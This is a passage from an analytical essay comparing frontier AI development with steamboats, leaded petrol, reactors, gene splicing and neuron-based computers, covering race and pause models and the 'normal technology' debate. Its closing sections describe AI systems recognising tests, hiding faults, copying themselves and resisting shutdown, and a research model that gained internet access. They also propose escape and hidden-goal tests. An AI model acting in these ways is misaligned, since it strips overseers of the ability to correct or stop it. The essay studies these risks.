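| 6% | Racing or pacing | About 17 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | Nearly 8 years |
| 20% | Pacing only | Any period |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. In that case, a delay of a few months between finishing a model and releasing it could be enough to break an agreement.

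Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from a half to three-quarters, the middle zone starts at 2.5 per cent instead of 5, and racing stops being stable at 7.5 per cent instead of 15. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' finding that a partial improvement in safety can tempt states to use something they had thought too dangerous.

But the firms could wait too long to pause. With the inputs in the table and a disaster rate of 10 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety research could catch up within about four years. Beyond that, they would keep racing because they would lose too much growth by waiting while the danger continued. This supports Amodei's sense of urgency, although nobody knows how many years safety research would need to catch up.

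### The assumptions most open to doubt

Both papers model two firms, but five or more companies are near the frontier. With perfect visibility, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* still works for any number of companies. Distrust, however, becomes a bigger problem as the number grows. If a company has four rivals and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only about 66 per cent.

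The firms in both papers also know the disaster rate and agree on it, whereas real company leaders and officials neither know it nor agree on it. With the inputs in the table, a company that sincerely puts the danger at 3 per cent will race even if its rivals put it at 10 per cent, and those rivals may be unable to distinguish it from a company that would never stop. Evidence about how dangerous frontier AI is could therefore encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would.

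In these models, a disaster costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any account of the harm to everyone else, which liability is meant to make them do. Because the firms in the models ignore that harm, a race can suit both of them and still be terrible for the public.

The assumption that safety research moves at a fixed speed is also doubtful. Companies can spend more on it, and AI may speed it up. If Amodei is right that researchers needed today's models before they could learn much about alignment, holding AI back very early would also have held back safety research.

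*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, but OpenAI resumed after eleven days. Fudenberg and Koh say that without this assumption the race is no longer guaranteed to end by a definite point, though the threat to resume might also help rivals stop earlier. They add that if finished systems stay dangerous, firms are restrained by how fast the danger is growing. A severe but steady danger would not stop them, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect by being careful.

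### Which proposals meet these conditions?

Embedded evaluators are the clearest attempt to improve detection, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives METR as an example of what could shorten the period of secrecy. The evaluators help only if rivals learn what they find. Anthropic's rivals learned from METR's November assessment that the company had probably sped up, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and the report described the situation at least a month earlier. That delay would matter little in most of the cases in the table, but the missing detail could matter more, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether Anthropic is holding back too.

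The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for could also improve detection, but someone has to develop them first. OpenAI's system can halt a job within 35 seconds, but it does not make it easier for outsiders to see that the job has stopped. The hotline with China is for reporting accidents, so it would not reveal how fast either country was developing AI, though using it might build a little trust.

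The staff statement probably builds more trust. Schulman signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and a company that sees its rivals' chief scientists on the list has some reason to think they would welcome a way to slow down. The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk for Amodei's call gives similar reassurance. But signing a statement or praising a call takes almost no sacrifice. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of willingness to slow down because the company lost working time, although they show only that it will stop when its own safeguards fail. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally is evidence against such willingness.

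The White House accord does little for either. Its outside evaluators might help with detection if the signatories agreed on a speed, but at present there is no slowdown to verify. Export controls may keep China further behind, but they do not help either country see what the other is doing and are unlikely to make China more trusting.

Amodei's compulsory wait and the speed limits in the SAFE AI Act would change what a company can gain from racing. They could therefore restrain companies that think the danger is too low to justify slowing down, which better detection and more trust cannot do. Both would still need inspectors, since a company could secretly use a new model to build the next one during the wait. An American law would also not cover Chinese developers, so Congress would have to decide how much of the American lead to give up while the third of Amodei's steps remained little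 more than a hotline.

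## Computers made of living neurons

Some laboratories and companies are building computers out of living brain cells. If the worry about frontier AI is that people are scaling an intelligence nobody understands, it should apply to these machines too.

The neurons are usually grown from a donor's skin or blood cells. Scientists treat these cells with chemicals that turn them back into stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell, and then grow brain tissue from them (Spichak, *Biocomputing*, 2026). Over about a year, the tissue forms a small sphere called a neural organoid. It has no blood vessels, so if it grows beyond a few millimetres, the cells in the middle run short of oxygen. Researchers can also grow neurons in a flat layer, which is simpler but less like a brain.

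Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A chip with a grid of electrodes can detect these pulses in the cells on top of it and apply a small voltage to make nearby cells fire. Software translates in both directions. For example, it might turn activity in one area into a command to steer left, then send the cells new pulses that depend on the result. Engineers call this a closed loop because the cells' activity affects the signals they receive next.

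### The Pong experiment

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected flat layers of mouse and human neurons to a version of Pong, an arcade game in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. The ball's height determined which electrodes fired, and the firing rate, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, gave more detail about the position. Activity in one area of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

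When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode gave the same burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The experiment tested a theory called the free energy principle, which implies that neurons will change their activity to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, unpredictable pulses after each miss should be enough to teach a culture to hit the ball.

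The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. Over 399 sessions, the researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies got longer with both kinds of neurons, but not with chips that had no cells, a paddle that moved at random, or neurons that received no information about the ball. In a second experiment, neurons that received the ball's position but no feedback after a miss did not improve either.

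This is fairly good evidence that the cultures learned something, but they played badly. The researchers counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally. The human neurons began worse than chips with no cells, so part of their improvement was catching up, although they finished ahead of every control group. Over three days of tests, the cultures showed no significant improvement from one day to the next, so whatever they learned may not have lasted.

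Much of the argument that followed was about the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many people use it to mean the ability to feel pain or pleasure, which matters morally because, as the Prindle Institute explains, anything that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it. Thirty neuroscientists objected to the claim of intelligent and sentient behaviour in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). The Pong team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had used the word in a technical and "deflationary" sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

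The two sides disagreed more about the language than about the cells. Kagan, the chief scientific officer of the Australian company Cortical Labs, had told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones, a brain researcher at the University of Edinburgh who had no part in the study, called it robust work on "simple" circuit responses. But a company that wants attention benefits from a word that most readers will take to mean feeling, however the paper defines it.

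### From a research programme to a product

*Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, including Kagan, 2023) sets out a programme to turn organoids into computers. The researchers want to make organoids larger and longer-lived, surround them with electrodes, connect them to sensors and to one another, and train them with feedback. They also want ethicists to work alongside the scientists from the start.

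Smirnova and colleagues' main argument for computers made of living neurons is efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer of roughly the same estimated speed needs 21 million watts. The Go program AlphaGo trained on 160,000 games, which would take a person more than 175 years to play at five hours a day. They accept that brains and computers do different tasks, and that today's cell cultures use a lot of energy for their size.

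Cortical Labs began selling a machine called the CL1 in March 2025. It cost $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. Customers can also use one over the internet. The Swiss company FinalSpark has rented out remote access to its organoids since 2023 and gave nine universities free use. Researchers use such systems mostly to study how neurons work and how drugs affect them.

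In August 2026 a rack of 20 CL1s began operating at the National University of Singapore. Its backers say it could reduce the power AI needs, but Stan (2026) notes in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that their announcement gave no energy figures. Cortical Labs rates a CL1 at about 25 watts. If it holds 800,000 neurons, it uses more than 100,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain does. Most of that power presumably runs the electronics and life support, and larger machines might spread it over more cells. But the brain's efficiency is not yet evidence that these computers are efficient.

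Computers made of living neurons still have modest abilities. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), from Cortical Labs and Honda, had cultures steer through a simulated grid by following something like a scent. They tried about 1,300 ways of translating between software and cells, over more than 4,000 hours, and only 12 produced consistent learning. Those 12 did better than a standard learning program given the same amount of practice, though software can normally practise much faster than living cells. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that organoids about a millimetre wide identified Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy when researchers combined their outputs.

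### How far this is from a brain

Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ. HotHardware gives 800,000, which is consistent with the 16 million that IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports for the whole Singapore rack. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000.

| | Neurons | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| One CL1 | 200,000 or 800,000 | Up to 6 months |
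| A large organoid | 1 to 2 million | Nearly 2 years at most in published work |
| A mouse brain | About 70 million | A few years |
| A human brain | 86 to 90 billion | Decades |

Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take roughly 110,000 CL1s at the higher count, which would cost a little over $2 billion at the bulk price. A frontier AI company could afford that, but nobody knows how to make so many cultures work as one system, and their cells would need replacing twice a year. Cortical Labs made a small start in October 2026 by linking 15 CL1s into a system called HIVE, which did better on learning tasks, according to *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026).

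### Who could get hurt

A culture of neurons is much easier to control than an AI agent. It can't copy itself to another computer, and it dies if someone stops feeding it. The main fear is that people might harm the culture. If cultures could suffer, they couldn't tell anyone, and a company running thousands of them might cause a great deal of suffering.

*Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the Pong system, uses the experimenters' own theory to argue that their design risks creating artificial suffering. The system gives neurons input that they change their activity to avoid, which is at least superficially like punishment. One of the Pong researchers, quoted in *Cosmos*, said that the cultures have no sense of reward or punishment. Avoidance is weak evidence of suffering, because bacteria also swim away from harmful chemicals and few people think they suffer. But nobody has a test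 that could show whether neurons in a dish do.

Donors also have interests at stake. Many stem cell lines come from people who gave broad consent to research, perhaps before anyone sold computers made of neurons. Some of them might be glad to help cure a disease but object to their cells being used to run a video game. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford University, says in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that controversial uses need more than blanket consent. He acknowledges that donors have raised no great outcry, but they can't object to uses they haven't heard of.

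### The Asilomar conference of 2025

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met to discuss organoids at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for gene splicing in 1975. The meeting's full report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, came out in September 2026. It concludes that existing oversight "cannot keep pace" with the science.

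The reasons it gives are mostly practical. University committees review one project at a time and don't look at the field as a whole. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and they ask scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. The American national academies produce a study only when someone pays for one. Organoid research barely existed 15 years ago and now occupies hundreds of laboratories, but nobody keeps a central record of how much is going on.

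That is a convincing case that oversight is slow. The conference's own report took ten months to appear, and the Singapore rack opened in the meantime. How much harm the delay does is less clear, because the participants thought today's organoids unlikely to be sentient. They argue that it would be wiser to set up monitoring now than to rush to do it later.

They agreed on the urgent need for ongoing monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates ethical problems. Some proposed comparing organoids with animals whose abilities are known, and setting levels of size and complexity that would trigger a mandatory review. But they did not choose an organisation to do any of this. The report recommends a two-to-three-year process to draft guidelines and design such an organisation.

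Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, the working groups did not ask anyone to stop, and they generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Patient advocates said that they did not want research to slow down. Those who represent families with severe autism or Alzheimer's disease have good reason to say so, since organoids may help to find treatments. That reason carries much less weight for organoids used as computers, and the report records some doubt about whether biocomputing meets any real need.

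### What the sceptics say

Greely thinks the popular name "mini-brains" is wrong. He told Undark that organoids "don't have the right architecture", and compared them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. They lack, for example, the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists think mammals need to be conscious, so nobody can establish that an organoid feels anything just by counting its neurons.

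A low neuron count is not fully reassuring either, because honeybees have fewer neurons than some organoids, and scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that honeybees are sentient. The architecture can also change, because researchers now join organoids that resemble different parts of the brain. Greely himself says that 20 carefully chosen organoids joined together could be about the size of a mouse brain. At 2 million neurons each, they would have 40 million, a little over half as many as a mouse. American law regulates experiments that cause pain to mice, but Greely says nobody regulates organoids.

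Another reason the Asilomar report gives for thinking that organoids don't feel is that an organoid in a dish has no senses and no way to act on the world. This reason is weaker for the cultures in biocomputers, which have artificial versions of both. That doesn't show that the cultures are conscious, but it makes them a sensible place to start monitoring.

Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that speculation about consciousness draws attention away from more immediate problems. They are concerned about researchers using AI to plan organoid experiments, interpret the results or control the stimulation in work that influences medical decisions. If an AI misread an organoid's response, for example, a doctor could choose the wrong drug and harm a patient, even if the system was not conscious.

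They are right that such problems are better understood and easier to act on. Thomas Hartung, one of the founders of organoid intelligence, also says that the experiments are still very far from anything that should trouble ethicists. But a register of experiments would take little attention from patients, and consent is already a problem whether or not organoids can feel. Waiting until organoid consciousness is no longer speculative could mean waiting forever, since scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness.

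### Is this a race?

Companies building these computers face commercial pressure, but they aren't in a race. Cortical Labs had raised $10 million by the time it launched the CL1, according to Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing*. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what Anthropic has raised. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark sell mainly to researchers, publish some of their methods and work with ethicists. Neither is known to have skipped a precaution because of competition from the other.

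The pressure mostly leads people to exaggerate. The Asilomar report criticises researchers who oversell their work to win funding, and the energy claims made for the Singapore rack fit that pattern. A real race could start if someone showed that neurons could do useful AI work with much less power, because AI companies would then pay a great deal for them. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers would be far more useful than quantum computers are today. Hartung thinks that training a biocomputer might take several years, which would limit its uses.

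The first of the four claims in the general worry applies best to these networks, because their abilities are growing without much understanding, though from a very low level. Zhou and colleagues found their 12 successful settings mainly by searching, and Jordan says that nobody yet knows how to train the networks reliably. There is little sign that competition stops anyone from waiting, so the full worry doesn't apply to every new substrate, at least not at this stage.

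The harm could be severe if neurons in a dish can ever suffer and people use large numbers of them. It would probably come slowly enough to learn from, because the cells take months to grow and can't yet do much. But it would be hard to notice, because a suffering culture might look much the same on a screen as one that was working well.

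## What the cases share, where they differ, and objections to the comparison

People began scaling all seven technologies before anyone fully understood the dangers, but they had different reasons and got very different results:

| Case | What people understood at the start | What drove the pace | How quickly harm showed | Could anyone undo it? | Who bore it | What closed the safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
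| Steamboat boilers | High pressure was dangerous, but the causes of explosions were in dispute | Demand for power, haste at landings, some racing | At once | Not the deaths, but owners could replace boilers | Passengers and crews | Gradual improvements, a better pump, the act of 1852 |
| Leaded petrol | Lead poisoned workers, but nobody knew what small doses did | Profit, and at first fear of competitors | Quickly in factories, over decades among the public | Exposure fell after the phase-out, but the damage remained | Factory workers, then mostly children | Independent research, catalytic converters, legal limits |
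| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Most of the physics, but not the role of lithium-7 | Fear of Germany, then of the Soviet Union | Within hours or days | No | People in Japan and the Marshall Islands | The 1963 treaty ended most fallout, but the arms race continued |
| Power reactors | How much heat a core gives off, but not whether emergency cooling would work | Rival manufacturers, hoped-for savings, government support | Within hours at Three Mile Island | Mostly, at great expense | Mainly owners and manufacturers | Advisers' warnings, containment buildings, new rules |
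| Gene splicing | The technique, but not the risk | Scientific rivalry, then the market for insulin | No known harm | Nobody could have recalled escaped bacteria | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | A seven-month halt, experiments, rules that loosened |
| Frontier AI | How to train a network, but not what it learns | Rival companies, investors, talk of China | Some at once, some perhaps hidden | Companies can withdraw a product but not published weights | Users and outsiders | Still open |
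| Living neurons | How neurons signal, but not whether a culture could feel | Research funding and a small market | None known, and suffering might not show | Unknown | Possibly the cultures, and donors | Still open |

### Patterns, and the cases that break them

Somebody usually foresaw the danger. Watt expected boilers to burst, Clark warned about lead dust four months before sales of leaded gasoline began, and Berg's group wrote its letter before gene splicing had hurt anyone. Castle Bravo is an exception, because its designers all overlooked the same reaction. AI has also drawn many warnings, but they are weak evidence that it is dangerous, since harmless technologies draw warnings too. The cases show more clearly that people often had grounds to investigate a danger and delayed doing so.

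Rivalry increased the pace at some stage in every case except living neurons, but companies without serious rivals can also be careless. In the case of leaded petrol, Ethyl neglected the danger to the public even after 1926, when it had little to fear from competitors. Ending a race would therefore remove only one of the reasons for carelessness.

When people could see a harm and trace its cause, they usually acted sooner. The treaty that ended most fallout came nine years after the Bravo test, and American regulators changed their rules soon after Three Mile Island. By contrast, children took in lead from petrol for about half a century before the United States limited it on health grounds. But visible harm did not always lead to quick action. The first deadly steamboat explosion was in 1816, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852.

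The people who were hurt usually had little say in the decision to scale. Reactors are the exception, since manufacturers and owners bore much of the loss themselves. They still built far beyond their experience, so making companies pay for their mistakes does not guarantee that they will be careful, at least when the losses come years after the sale.

Sellers seldom closed the safety gap alone. Congress, the courts and outsiders such as Patterson were responsible for much of the progress. Gene splicing is an exception, because the people who wanted to use the technique themselves stopped. They also had less to lose by stopping than a company would, and laboratory workers would have been among the first infected by anything that escaped.

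Each of these patterns rests on six cases at most, so they are more useful as questions to ask about AI than as laws. Frontier AI also differs from all five historical cases in two relevant ways. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and they help to design their successors.

### Do people only remember the disasters?

A collection of disasters makes haste look more dangerous than it is. Suppose people feared 100 new technologies and 10 did serious harm. If historians wrote about nine of the harmful ones but only nine of the 90 harmless ones, half of their histories would describe a disaster, although the true rate was one in ten.

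People feared encryption at first and later accepted it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s because it would help criminals hide their messages. The government limited exports, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorists did use dynamite widely after its invention, and governments expanded surveillance in response.

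The choice of cases can also mislead by shaping which risks people worry about. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with conquests by small, well-equipped groups. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. Anyone who starts from conquests will worry about a few powerful systems taking control, rather than the needless restrictions that would worry someone who starts from encryption. Both sets of cases are real, but they don't establish how likely either outcome is with AI.

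The selection objection is right that these cases can't establish a base rate, and adding more disasters would not change that. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a company can control the research on its own product for forty years, though not how likely that is to happen again.

Selection can also hide harm, because a slow poison that nobody has traced doesn't appear on any list of disasters. If Patterson had not been trying to date the Earth, people might have dismissed warnings about leaded petrol as alarmist for much longer.

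To estimate how often warnings come true, researchers would have to list them before anyone knew the outcome and then follow every one. They would also have to decide which technologies are enough like AI to count. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and that this is one reason forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. If so, a better list of technologies would correct people's impression of history but would not produce a trustworthy estimate of AI risk.

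### "AI as Normal Technology"

That remark comes from a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Inventing better AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products are different processes with different speeds. Most benefits and harms come from use.
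2. Use spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. Of about 50 kinds of system that predict people's behaviour or future, most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
3. Organisations also take a long time to change. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much more once their owners had redesigned them around it.
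4. People therefore have time to keep control. An AI system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and its users can add audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.
5. Since the risks are hard to know in advance, governments should invest mainly in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They should avoid trying to confine powerful AI to a few organisations.

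Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government could make things worse by preparing for the wrong future. In their view, guarding against a superintelligence calls for central control of AI, while guarding against people who misuse ordinary AI calls for spreading it widely, so that defenders have it too and no single failure affects everyone. They doubt that a compromise would solve this, and recommend starting with measures that help in both cases, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

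They also think society knows how to deal with competitive races. The owners of clothing factories, meatpacking plants, mines and steamboats all cut safety until regulation made them pay for more of the harm. With self-driving cars, safety and commercial success have gone together so far. Waymo was careful and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. Social media has gone less well, and one reason they give is that nobody can easily trace a harm to a particular product, which was also a problem with lead.

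Their comparison with nuclear power is less convincing. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because a reactor accident does most of its damage at home. But American officials spoke of a nuclear power race in the 1950s, and domestic manufacturers raced each other. The argument also covers only harm that stays local, whereas an AI agent can break into computers in any country.

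#### How the argument fared in 2026

Events of 2026 support the claim about slow economic change fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk, found average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. In a September note, Narayanan wrote that AI produced nearly all the code at many software companies, but that these companies still needed programmers and were releasing software only moderately faster. In November, Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). This is an observer's impression, but it fits the economic figures.

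The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply written in 2025, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that AI companies are bold, expert and lightly regulated. It makes a similar point about medicine, where there was still no good AI tool for sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval.

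The evidence on AI research in 2026 favours this reply. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in May Anthropic credited its model Claude with 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its own software. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. A company can speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise, so laboratories can change quickly while the economy changes slowly.

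Harm can also begin before a product exists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the risk comes from how AI is used, but OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 because a research model had gained access to the internet. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Against attackers, their argument depends on better defences, because the slow spread of AI through the economy is little help.

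Their position has become more conditional. In 2025 they thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single moment when AI began to improve itself. In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. In the September note, Narayanan added that people stay in control as long as they do the tasks that link one automated step to the next. This balance "can break" in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without them. Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate such a loop than to limit computing power.

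In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards such a loop. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with METR's finding that models are much weaker at work nobody can grade automatically.

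Narayanan and Amodei agree more than the titles of their essays suggest, since both want limits on AI that improves itself without people in control. They still disagree about what would follow. Narayanan thinks that even a closed loop of self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence, because experiments and institutions would hold it back. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to overcome many of these obstacles. It accepts that progress may be continuous, but points out that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, correctly adds that AI's gradual effects so far don't prove that it belongs with older technologies, though they don't prove that it is different either.

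#### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on nuclear weapons worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Preventing the spread of dangerous abilities would therefore require ever stricter controls, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make those controls ineffective.

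They are probably right about abilities that already exist. Frontier systems look more like uranium, because they depend on scarce chips and very large data centres, most of them in the United States. A rule that slowed only the most capable systems would not have to control every model in the world. The delay might last only a few months or years, but defences take time to build, so it could help resilience.

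They recommend measures that seem worthwhile in any case, including AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But their plan relies on governments to invest in such measures, which they admit governments have been poor at doing. Resilience also depends on society still working after the initial harm and being able to repair itself.

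### Does delay also postpone the lessons?

Engineers learn a lot about safety from products in use, so delaying a release may delay what they learn as well as the danger. Some faults are too rare to find in a laboratory. If a model does something harmful once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. In a service that handles 10 million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

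Other faults appear because users do things the designers never imagined. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the makers of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations of more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved bizarrely in long ones. Self-driving cars improved over more than two decades by driving in gradually harder conditions, which produced the data for the next improvement. If some failures are bound to happen, it may also be better to have them early, while the systems are weak and people can still fix the problems.

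These are good reasons to release AI systems in stages, and the history of steamboats supports them up to a point. Explosions per mile were falling long before the effective law, probably because boilermakers and crews learned from experience, but people were dying in the meantime. How many faults are tolerable while people learn depends on how much harm one fault could do, so ten wrong refunds a day are tolerable, but ten faults a day are not if any of them could start an epidemic.

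Using a technology reveals whether it is safe only if the harm appears soon enough, someone can trace it, and someone with the power to act is paying attention. Leaded petrol met none of these conditions. Most American drivers came to use it, which should have produced a great deal of evidence about its safety, but for decades hardly anyone collected that evidence independently.

People can also learn without scaling. The Franklin Institute burst its test boilers in a quarry, and government scientists fed altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. Reactor makers could have stopped at a medium size for a few years. Similarly, an AI company could hold back its next model while it kept its current models in use and studied how they fail. The objection therefore counts heavily against a ban on use but much less against pacing.

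Pacing would itself postpone some lessons, because a more capable model may fail in ways that today's models can't. How many depends on how closely the next model resembles the current one. If AI also comes to need less practice, its abilities could grow with very little use, while people would still need time to find out how it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need decades of driving.

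### Will there be a second attempt?

Some people who fear AI think these histories are too reassuring, because in all five, society survived its mistakes and had time to correct at least some of them. In the 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, von Neumann took comfort in his belief that humanity had survived similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen agrees that people have done surprisingly well, but doubts that this will continue if AI makes new dangers appear much faster.

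The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose a civilisation faces five dangers. If each has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving them all is 59 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, its chance of survival is 95 per cent. In either case, any surviving historians will find a perfect record. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence should raise the odds of the safer world, relative to the more dangerous one, by a factor of only about 1.6. Most of the dangers in the table could never have destroyed civilisation, so the record contains very few real tests.

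People could correct past technologies because the technologies themselves did not resist. When Ethyl fought the limits on lead in petrol, the resistance came from a company, which a court could overrule. An AI system might be able to hide its faults from inspectors, copy itself to other computers and work against anyone who tried to shut it down. In that case, people might be unable to fix it after the first serious failure, and engineers would have to get the system right without ever having seen one fail.

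That argument assumes that some future AI will be inclined to resist correction and capable enough to succeed. The historical cases cannot establish either point. No boiler, bomb or reactor had goals, so their history is not evidence for or against the idea that an AI will defend its own. Mirror bacteria are the closest comparison, because they could spread without any intention and nobody could recall them, but nobody has made any.

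Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, clarify the burden of proof by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps. Something has to go wrong, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and then defeat attempts to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. People live in many places and circumstances, so even a terrible disaster would not necessarily kill everyone or prevent recovery. People could also lose control gradually, they add, by handing over so many decisions that they could no longer realistically take them back, in which case there might be no single failure to learn from.

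Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They don't mean that it is silly. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether the assumptions behind AI catastrophe are true. They expect deception by AI to be an engineering problem that developers can manage, partly because they can examine a model's internals. People who fear there will be no second attempt expect a sufficiently capable system to defeat such checks. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

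- *Inclination.* Researchers could measure how often models try to avoid being shut down or retrained when nobody has told them to, and whether this becomes more common as models grow more capable.
- *Ability.* In a sealed copy of a real network, a model could try to escape and keep running while defenders with AI of their own try to stop it. OpenAI already has its strongest models test its containment.
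- *Detection.* Teams could search for hidden goals in a mixture of flawed and sound models without knowing which are which, unlike the teams in the exercise Amodei described.
- *Recovery.* Companies and governments could practise restoring hospitals, banks and power supplies after losing control of the AI systems they depend on.

If a model resists shutdown in a test, that shows it will do so at least sometimes. Accepting shutdown is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the test, so that result is reassuring only if researchers can also read enough of the model's internals to rule this out. Tests on today's models also can't directly show what a much more capable model would do.

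The most useful evidence would probably come from tracking the same safety methods across several generations of models. If methods developers settled on for one generation kept working on the next without repairs, that would be some reason to think people can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. If the methods failed on each new generation, the case for waiting before building the next would be much stronger, even if nobody had yet been hurt.
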